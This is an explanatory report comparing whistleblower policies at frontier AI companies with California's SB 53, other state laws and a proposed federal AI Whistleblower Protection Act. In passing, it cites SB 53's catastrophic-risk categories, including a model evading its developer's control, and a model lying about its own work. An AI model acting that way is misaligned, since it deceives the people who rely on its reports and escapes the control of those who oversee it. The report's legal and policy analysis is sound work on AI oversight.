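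Employees may also be unable to enforce these promises. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal right unless it clearly says so. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, an employee might have to rely on whatever protection a statute gave her.

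That matters because internal reporting can be dangerous. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures in which people who had first reported internally accounted for 75% of successful cases in 2021 but 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups of people. If the groups were the same, those who reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is likely, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

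### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the risks of more capable models. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, covered illegal conduct and other misconduct.

An employee could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer went to the company's president instead. AIWI praised Anthropic for committing to monitor and review how well the system worked, which no other frontier AI company had publicly done. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated version that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

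Tying the policy to a company document helps employees because they only have to show that Anthropic may not be doing what it promised, not that it broke the law or that anyone is in danger. But Anthropic writes those promises and can change them. In February 2026 it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, replacing a commitment to pause in certain circumstances with a weaker one that depends partly on what competitors do. After that, an employee who saw the company carry on in those circumstances might no longer have had a breach to report. OpenAI's category of safety concerns is less vulnerable to such changes because it covers any risk of harm, whether or not the company has promised to prevent it.

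### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies at an event in Washington on 30 July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. It asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first and, later, evidence of how well those policies work. This is a modest request, since companies such as Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen already publish a good deal about their whistleblowing systems. According to AIWI (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier AI company that had published a policy at the time.

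Anthropic followed within five months. AIWI described it as the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous, because California's law on frontier AI was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and OpenAI's revised policy, published eleven days after the law took effect, cites it by name. The campaign may have persuaded Anthropic to publish a document it could have kept internal, but it's hard to separate the campaign's influence from the law's.

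Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published a full whistleblowing policy when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026. Google's public code of conduct tells staff where to take concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta makes a whistleblower policy available to the people it covers, and told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks, including anonymously. Those reports would ultimately go to Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, among others. xAI says its employees are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Asked in 2025 why its policy wasn't public, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it applied only to xAI employees. That is a poor reason to keep it private, because outsiders want to know whether those employees can safely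 warn them.

### How the policies score

The index rates each company's whistleblowing policy from zero to ten on each of 29 items. For each of five companies, the table shows the average score, three of the scores closest to the letter's demands, and the panel's grade for governance as a whole.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a policy | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
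| Average policy score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Secrecy and non-disparagement contracts can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going public | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance grade | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

The most surprising score is Google's ten for protecting people who go public, the demand that companies resist most. The score is based on Google's answers to the institute's survey, which describe a policy that outsiders can't read. Google may offer this protection, but an employee would be unwise to rely on it without seeing the exact wording. OpenAI's five presumably reflects its appendix for EU staff.

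Some of the scores look wrong. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way reporting even though, according to its policy, the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. Changing that zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's. AIWI and the institute also disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate route for complaints about senior executives. The differences between the top three companies are therefore too small to mean much, unlike the gap between them and xAI.

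All five companies score zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. A policy can earn high marks for its wording even if nobody uses it or the company fires those who do, and the institute's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. One of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell, endorsed the 2024 letter, so the panel isn't neutral about whistleblowing.

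### Whether staff trust the channels

Employees' views of these systems matter more than reviewers' views, but there is little good evidence of what employees think. AIWI believes that many employees don't learn that their company has a whistleblowing system until it's too late, but it gives no figure. The Future of Life Institute would like each company to survey its staff anonymously and have at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it lists on reporting culture at nine companies includes no such survey. The institute also ran its own survey, but it sent the questions to the companies, so the answers came from management.

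An independent survey of employees would have problems too. People with strong feelings are the most likely to answer, and those most afraid of being identified may not answer at all. Even with a random sample of 100 people, the result could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The 70% target could also hide the problem. A company of 2,000 people could meet it even if 600 were afraid to speak. If those 600 included everyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, the company would meet the target with none of its testers willing to give a warning.

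### Help from outside the companies

Employees who don't trust their company's system now have more people to turn to than the letter's signatories did. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before raising it internally, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest. A whistleblower lawyer can work out which laws apply, check employees' contracts for ways the company could take back their equity, and help them document the problem without breaking the law. AIWI puts people in touch with nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and offers grants to help them pay for their defense.

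AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant to help employees find out whether a technical worry is justified, which a lawyer can't tell them. An employee asks a question anonymously over a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and she and AIWI jointly choose independent experts to answer it. She might ask whether it's normal to release a model without repeating its biosecurity tests after further training. If the experts say this is routine and harmless, she avoids raising a false alarm, and if they are very worried, she knows it's worth consulting a lawyer.

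The ban on confidential information keeps her within her contract, but it means the experts can judge only a general practice, not the test results that worry her. Adding detail makes their answer more useful but also makes it easier for her employer to work out who asked. The signatories wanted an independent organisation that could receive concerns with the company's agreement, and Third Opinion has no such agreement. METR's temporary arrangement with Anthropic, which allows staff to share confidential information with outside investigators, comes closer to what they wanted.

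### Four tests for laws and policies

The four demands were addressed to companies, but they can also serve as a standard for laws. Each becomes a question with a yes-or-no answer:

1. **Criticism:** Does the rule stop a company from using contracts or vested equity to silence risk-related criticism?
2. **Anonymous reporting:** Does it guarantee current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, a regulator and an independent expert organisation?
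3. **Open discussion:** Does it protect current and former employees who raise a risk in public without revealing trade secrets?
4. **Last resort:** Does it protect people who give the public confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed, or when no adequate route exists?

A rule fails a test if it covers only illegal conduct or leaves out a necessary part, such as one of the three recipients of anonymous reports. The tests are strict, so a law could fail all four and still help a lot of people.

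OpenAI passes the criticism test if we take its word that it has voided the old clauses. It fails on anonymous reporting because its compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the board and its hotline doesn't lead to any independent organisation. It fails on open discussion because its promise not to retaliate covers people who report internally or to an authority, but not those who speak in public. It fails the last-resort test everywhere except perhaps in the European Union, where the law provides the protection.

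## California's 2025 law and the other states

Employees often can't enforce a company's whistleblowing policy, so they may need a statute to protect them if the company retaliates. Most people who work on frontier models are in California, which has long protected employees who report violations of the law. Since 1 January 2026 it has also protected some AI employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But the new protection leaves out contractors and perhaps most engineers, and it doesn't cover anyone who goes to the public.

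### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer can't make or enforce a policy that stops employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. This covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach, even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety tester. The section also forbids retaliation.

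The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* illustrates the gap in section 1102.5 with an example. If a company deploys a model that its own tests have shown to be dangerous, but breaks no law or regulation by doing so, the section doesn't protect a tester who warns the government.

Other California rules fill only a little of this gap. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for employees, lists unsafe working conditions among the things they can report. That would help a technician report faulty ventilation in a laboratory, but most of the people threatened by a dangerous model are outside the workplace.

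California courts also let employees sue over a dismissal that violates an established public policy. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that this already gives AI employees significant rights. The Institute for Law & AI is less confident about such court-made protections, because even a lawyer often can't predict how a court will apply them to particular facts. Employees need to know whether they are protected before they decide to risk their careers.

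### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

Governor Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and added a separate chapter on whistleblowers to the Labor Code.

The chapter applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

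In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Companies don't always reveal how much computing power they use, so this count may have been too low even then, and the number of developers has probably grown since. The law protects only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, which would generally exclude a Google DeepMind researcher in London.

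SB 53 is much less clear about which employees at these companies it covers. It defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents are nearly the same four kinds that developers must report to the state, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but for whistleblowers they also include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes only property loss.

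The head of a biosecurity testing team is plainly a covered employee and someone who runs the payroll system isn't, but a security engineer who guards the model weights is harder to classify. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a large share of the staff. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only part of it. A court may have to decide, probably after the employee has already lost her job.

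Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice once a year. A company that sends yearly notices must decide which employees it considers covered, unless it sends them to everyone. An employee who receives one would have some evidence that she is covered.

The definition doesn't mention former employees, so someone who resigns first and reports later may get no protection.

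### Dangers that a covered employee can report

Under SB 53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger".

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

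- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude some serious dangers. A risk of exactly 50 deaths isn't enough. The Institute for Law & AI notes that if a model might contribute to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, the risk might never count. A cyberattack doesn't count if a human directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack is. The institute also lists, as an excluded danger, a model that offers excellent guidance on making conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks.

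SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity and still did lasting harm to people's health. The exclusion would matter most if, as Kokotajlo expects, the White House became a partner in a secret AGI project.

Luskin and the Institute both worry that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether their concern is serious enough. I think some dangers are easier to judge than others. A tester who finds that a model helps with a contagious pathogen can reasonably believe that it could harm more than 50 people, but would have much more trouble estimating how many people a model might hurt by lying about its own work.

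SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, before it has hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, apart from predictions of mass casualties or extreme damage, employees get protection only after somebody has been hurt. This seems to confuse two parts of the statute. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees the law covers, not what they can report. A frightened employee could make the same mistake, since journalists who studied the law closely seem to have made it.

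Breaches of the Act may turn out to be more useful to report. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company releases a model that its framework required it to hold back, it has broken the law.

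Any employee can report that kind of breach, not only covered employees, because section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of any statute. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expansion SB 53's major success. The expansion's weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can make major changes to it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

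### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who is authorized to investigate or correct the problem. She can go to officials without reporting to the company first.

Luskin complains that the statute doesn't make clear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This matters little in practice, since the federal attorney general is a federal authority anyway. A bigger problem is that the statute doesn't define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress.

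The state Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, isn't on the list. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so an employee could still report a breach of the law to the office, but the section doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list either.

Employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Institute writes that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements, but this seems too strong. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the attorney general or the relevant agency must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call, though this does not guarantee permanent confidentiality.

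### Contracts and the internal process

SB 53 fixes a weakness in section 1102.5, which forbids employers from using a "rule, regulation, or policy" to prevent reports but doesn't mention contracts. An early draft had the same wording, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that it probably wouldn't cover an individual confidentiality agreement. The final text adds contracts, so a frontier developer can't sign or enforce one that prevents a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects, even if she signed it years ago.

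The ban wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's exit agreements from silencing people in public, because it covers only reports to the listed recipients. The company probably couldn't cancel a covered employee's equity for going to the attorney general, since that would be retaliation. But OpenAI had threatened the equity of departing employees who might later criticise it publicly.

Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give an employee who reports monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

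For covered employees, this improves on OpenAI's policy, which doesn't guarantee updates during the review of an AI safety concern and lets the compliance team decide whether to tell the board. But a report made just after a quarterly update could take nearly three months to reach the directors, longer than the two months available to act on the leaked memo in *AI 2027*.

SB 53 lets employees use the internal process if they have a good-faith concern, but its ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. For example, a tester might honestly misread an ambiguous result and report it anonymously. If her managers identify and dismiss her, and a court finds her belief sincere but unreasonable, the law won't protect her. The Institute adds that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Identifying them would be easier if only covered employees could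 use the process.

### Proving retaliation

The rules on proof favour employees. Suppose a tester goes to the attorney general, and a week later her company dismisses her, saying she had been missing deadlines. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. If the judge thought this was 60% likely, the company would probably lose, because clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

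This rule partly answers the complaint by Sayidali and her co-authors that almost nobody could prove retaliation when an employer has another explanation. The rule already applied to reports of lawbreaking, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 947 (Wilk)*, an analysis of a different bill. SB 53 extends it to covered employees who report dangers that break no law.

A court can also issue an early temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. It must consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to speak without one. The order stays in force during an appeal. This could be valuable if dangerous AI is developed soon, because an employee who won back their job after three years of litigation would return too late to help monitor the models released in the meantime.

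Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much money a successful employee would get. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that employees can sue for damages, court orders and legal fees. Luskin objects that the statute doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, an omission she expects to cause more litigation. The chapter mentions only court orders and legal fees, but these are in addition to any remedies under other state laws. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available. Luskin also notes that SB 53 doesn't override arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to keep the dispute out of court.

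The public penalty for retaliation is small. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes or so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a large developer fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but not for retaliation. A lawsuit would be a stronger deterrent, but the employee would have to bring it herself.

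### Three workers who find the same danger

Suppose three people working for a large frontier developer in San Francisco learn that its new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen. The managers plan to release it anyway. One evaluates models for biological risks. Another is an engineer who makes the model run faster and has seen the result in a shared folder. The third is a freelance contractor hired for a month to look for weaknesses.

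| Who reports to the attorney general | The company has broken no law | The company has also broken the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer outside safety work | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Freelance contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

The evaluator is in the best position because assessing this risk is her job. She doesn't have to identify a law the company has broken, and her test results give her reasonable cause to think the model could contribute to mass casualties. If she took the same results to a journalist, SB 53 wouldn't protect her.

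To be clearly protected, the engineer needs a breach of the law to report. If the company's framework rules out releasing such a model without stronger safeguards, she can report the release as a breach. She could also report the company for falsely announcing that the model had passed its biosecurity tests. But before the release there may be no breach to report, so she might get clear protection only once the model is public, when her warning would be much less useful.

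The contractor may know as much as the evaluator, but both Californian laws protect only employees. The Institute suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but someone who freelanced for a month would have a weak case. If the contractor worked for a specialist testing firm, section 1102.5 would seem to bar that firm from punishing her for reporting lawbreaking, though the AI company could still stop hiring the firm.

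This is a serious omission because frontier AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

### From SB 1047 to the final text

*SB 1047*, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected more people. It defined "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". Contractors' staff could also have used its internal reporting process, with the same anonymity and protection. The process would have covered reports of a breach of any law, misleading statements about the company's safety plans, or a failure to tell employees about known risks.

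More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill on 9 September 2024, according to the National Law Review. He vetoed it later that month. His main objection was that it applied strict standards to the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Their June 2025 report noted that a company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of whistleblower reports. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put similar protections into SB 53.

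An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, which the Institute for Law & AI called "close to ideal". The draft was stricter than the final law about the size of the danger, which had to threaten more than 100 people instead of more than 50.

Major amendments published on 5 September 2025, at the end of the legislative session, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected. The amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

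SB 1047 counted contractors and advisers as employees only if they were "involved with" assessing, managing, or addressing risk. The final version of SB 53 applied a similar test to employees themselves, which excluded some of them from protection. It also changed "involved with" to "responsible for".

Nobody has publicly said who asked for this. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he couldn't remember many details, and his office declined to name those involved.

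### Whether the narrowing was justified

Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that AI companies didn't need special whistleblower rules. They said existing law set a clear standard because it protected reports of illegal conduct. In AI research, by contrast, people can disagree in good faith about what is dangerous.

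It is usually easier to judge whether something is illegal than whether it is a "substantial" danger. Even so, the federal law that protects government employees covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for the aviation, car and rail industries and found that those laws also protected contractors and people who reported safety hazards.

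Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, gave the newspaper a more practical defence. He said that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly, and that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets and damaging publicity. Anthropic supported the amended bill and praised its whistleblower protections as clear. A defender could add that covered employees are best able to tell a real danger from a harmless oddity.

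I find the argument about trade secrets unconvincing. SB 53 protects reports to managers and to officials such as the attorney general, not to newspapers or competitors, and employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. If the state worried about how officials would handle secrets, it could protect more people and require them to report to one secure office, as the Institute for Law & AI suggested.

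A better argument is that engineers who don't understand biology might raise false alarms, sending the attorney general many worthless reports that somebody would have to read. But a mistaken report to an official does little lasting damage.

Narrow coverage does more harm when fewer of the people who know about a danger are covered employees. Suppose 36 people know, 12 of them are covered, and each of the 36 independently has a 1% chance of reporting. The chance of at least one report is about 30%. If legal protection triples a person's chance to 3%, protecting only the 12 raises the chance of a report to about 45%, while protecting everyone raises it to about 67%. If all 36 were safety evaluators, they would all be covered and the restriction would have no effect. These numbers are invented, but the restriction probably does the most harm when the evidence reaches people outside the safety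 team.

The critics therefore seem right that the law should protect more people. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft that covered more people, and were disappointed by the final law. But SB 53 still gives safety evaluators new protection, and its publication rules create more breaches that any employee can report.

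### New York, Illinois and California's auditing laws

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no special whistleblower rules. An earlier version did, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those rules covered employees and contractors and set a penalty of $10,000 per violation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that New York would rely on its general whistleblower law instead.

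This may have left AI workers in New York better off than those in California. The general law covers employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it doesn't list which dangers qualify. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law also covers contractors, and that a significant danger to even one person can be enough to qualify. All three workers in the pathogen example would therefore have a good chance of protection in New York, whether or not their company had broken a law.

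Illinois employees also don't have to rely on SB 315, the state's frontier AI law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The engineer in the pathogen example could use this law without finding a broken promise. But most people who build frontier models work in California, so these broader laws protect relatively few of them.

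Laws on auditing can help whistleblowers without mentioning them. If California requires an AI company to hire an auditor and give it accurate information, an employee who sees the company mislead the auditor can report a breach of state law under section 1102.5. An early version of SB 813, a Californian proposal for private bodies to set AI standards, would have required those bodies to explain how they planned to implement and enforce whistleblower protections. These plans might have improved companies' internal policies, but they wouldn't by themselves have given a dismissed employee the right to sue.

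### Early use and the four tests

There is little public evidence yet of how well SB 53's protections work. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports. A summary showing no reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody had seen a reportable danger, that nobody trusted the protections, or that people had reported to their managers or to federal officials instead.

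SB 53 fails all four tests drawn from the "Right to Warn" letter:

- **Criticism:** It stops companies from using contracts to block reports to officials and managers, but not from using them to block public criticism.
- **Anonymous reporting:** It comes closest here, since covered employees can report anonymously inside the company and the directors must see their reports. But it provides no route to an independent expert organisation, doesn't clearly include former employees, and doesn't require companies to let employees verify their anonymity.
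- **Open discussion:** It doesn't protect employees who discuss a risk in public, even if they reveal no secrets.
- **Last resort:** It doesn't protect people who go public after other routes have failed, even if the danger is imminent.

Section 1102.5 also fails the four tests. The general laws in New York and Illinois cover more dangers, but none of the tests is about which dangers an employee can report to officials. A covered evaluator in San Francisco now has decent legal protection if she reports the pathogen result to the attorney general, but that protection doesn't cover calling a newspaper if the attorney general does nothing.

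## Federal law and the bills before Congress

A federal law could protect people at AI companies in every state, including the engineers and contractors California's 2025 law leaves out. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to do this, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect nearly everyone who works for an AI company and reports a serious danger to officials, even if the company has broken no law. But it wouldn't protect people who warn the public, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

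### What federal law protects now

Congress wrote most of the existing protections to deal with fraud and other crimes. They cover an employee of an AI company only if the danger she has seen involves such a crime.

Securities law offers the most help. Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects people who make those reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders to the government or a manager. Staff at Google and Meta already have the Sarbanes-Oxley protection. Anthropic's staff would gain it if the company listed on the stock market, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* said was anticipated in November 2026.

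These laws would help a researcher whose company had misled investors about a failed safety test, but probably not one who could report only the failure itself.

The SEC also pays for useful information. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Institute for Law & AI, 2025). The SEC already has strong powers to demand documents, so these awards suggest that insiders remain useful even to a well-informed regulator.

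It is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this wouldn't cover a report to Congress.

A law protecting employees of federal contractors comes closer to what AI employees need, because it covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It might help staff at AI companies that sell to the government, but a company would probably argue that the law doesn't apply to dangers unrelated to its government contract.

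Employees may also fear that the company will sue them for revealing its secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester could give a prosecutor confidential results showing that her company had defrauded a customer. But the immunity doesn't stop the company from firing her, and it may not apply if the results show a danger that isn't illegal.

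Bullock and Arnold illustrate the remaining gap with a hypothetical case. A company finds that, with a little manipulation, its new model can carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars in damage. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, misrepresents its test results in public and releases the model. An employee who told the government before a disaster couldn't count on any protection, though a prosecutor might find afterwards that the company had broken a law.

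Bullock and Arnold wrote this before California passed SB 53, but the new law might not help the employee either. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and the law excludes cyberattacks that a human directs.

### Who could report, and what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against a "covered individual" for making certain reports. Covered individuals are current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. An employer is anyone in business who pays them for work, so the bill would apply to a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as to OpenAI.

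These people could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An engineer who found model weights on a poorly protected server could report it without showing that a theft would hurt anyone. This part of the bill would therefore help people who want AI companies to guard their models better, even though secrecy and whistleblowing often conflict.

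They could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. The term also includes "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second part protects people who report a danger even if no law has been broken, as the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and because it covers development and use, it applies to systems that a company has never released.

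An employee who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if her belief was reasonable. She could report the problem to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague she reasonably believed could deal with it. She would not have to report it to the company first.

This bill would protect a safety evaluator, an engineer or a freelance contractor who told the Attorney General that a model helps with making a pathogen, even if releasing the model were legal. In California, only the evaluator clearly has that protection.

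The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the word "lawful" could cause trouble. If a report contained trade secrets and described a danger that involved no violation of law, the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act might not apply, and the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. The employee could leave out the secret details, but officials might need them to judge the danger. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

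### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay wasn't due to the employee's bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The rules on proof would favour employees in the same way as SB 53's.

The six-year period for bringing a claim, which The Legal 500 highlights, applies to the lawsuit. Before suing, an employee would have to complain to the Secretary under the procedure in a law for aviation workers, which gives them only 90 days to complain. A company could therefore argue that an employee who waited four months had lost her case, so employees would be unwise to rely on the six years. Congress should state a deadline for the complaint in the bill itself.

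An employee who wins her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill offers no reward like those the SEC pays.

Under the bill, no contract or company policy could take these rights away, and an arbitration agreement couldn't keep a retaliation case out of court. The bill would therefore void the part of OpenAI's old exit release in which departing staff gave up whistleblower retaliation claims. It also covers discrimination after someone has left, so OpenAI couldn't cancel former employees' equity because they went to Congress.

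The bill would have done little for Daniel Kokotajlo, however. It protects only reports to officials, whereas he put his equity at risk by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI.

### The bill beside SB 53

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 (California, in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any employer | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| People | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
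| Lawful dangers | Poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Danger from a catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Lawbreaking | Federal law, if connected with AI | The 2025 Act |
| Weak security | Any lapse that could let someone acquire an advanced model | Only if it breaks the Act or creates a catastrophic danger |
| Recipients | Attorney General, agencies, Congress, managers and colleagues able to act | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and authorised covered colleagues |
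| Anonymous internal process | Not required | Required of large developers |
| Remedies | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Court orders and legal fees, plus any remedies under other state laws |
| Contracts | Can't waive rights or force arbitration | Can't block protected reports, but may force arbitration |
| Going public | Not protected | Not protected |

The federal bill is broader than California's SB 53 in most rows, but it requires no anonymous process, and neither measure protects people who go public. The comparison is a little unfair to California, because SB 53 passed after months of bargaining and no committee has amended the federal bill. Late amendments narrowed SB 53's coverage, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and AI companies might ask for similar changes if the federal bill came close to passing.

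### The case for passing it as it stands

Bullock and Arnold think the bill does almost everything an AI whistleblower law should. They give most weight to its protection for people who report dangers that break no law, because the law often takes years to catch up with a new technology. Napster, for example, started in 1999, and courts were still working out in 2005 which file-sharing services were legal.

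They also argue that the bill would place very little burden on companies. A company could comply by not punishing people who lawfully gave important information to the government, and it wouldn't have to run a test, file a report or delay a product.

Bullock and Arnold note that the bill protects only reports made to officials or inside the company. This is their answer to the objection that a disgruntled employee could use such a law as cover for taking secrets to a competitor. They acknowledge that the limit also leaves employees who go to journalists or watchdog groups unprotected. They also expect the words "substantial and specific" to exclude highly speculative fears about the future. That could seriously limit protection for someone worried about loss of control, since the evidence may stay ambiguous until late.

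### Five groups of amendments

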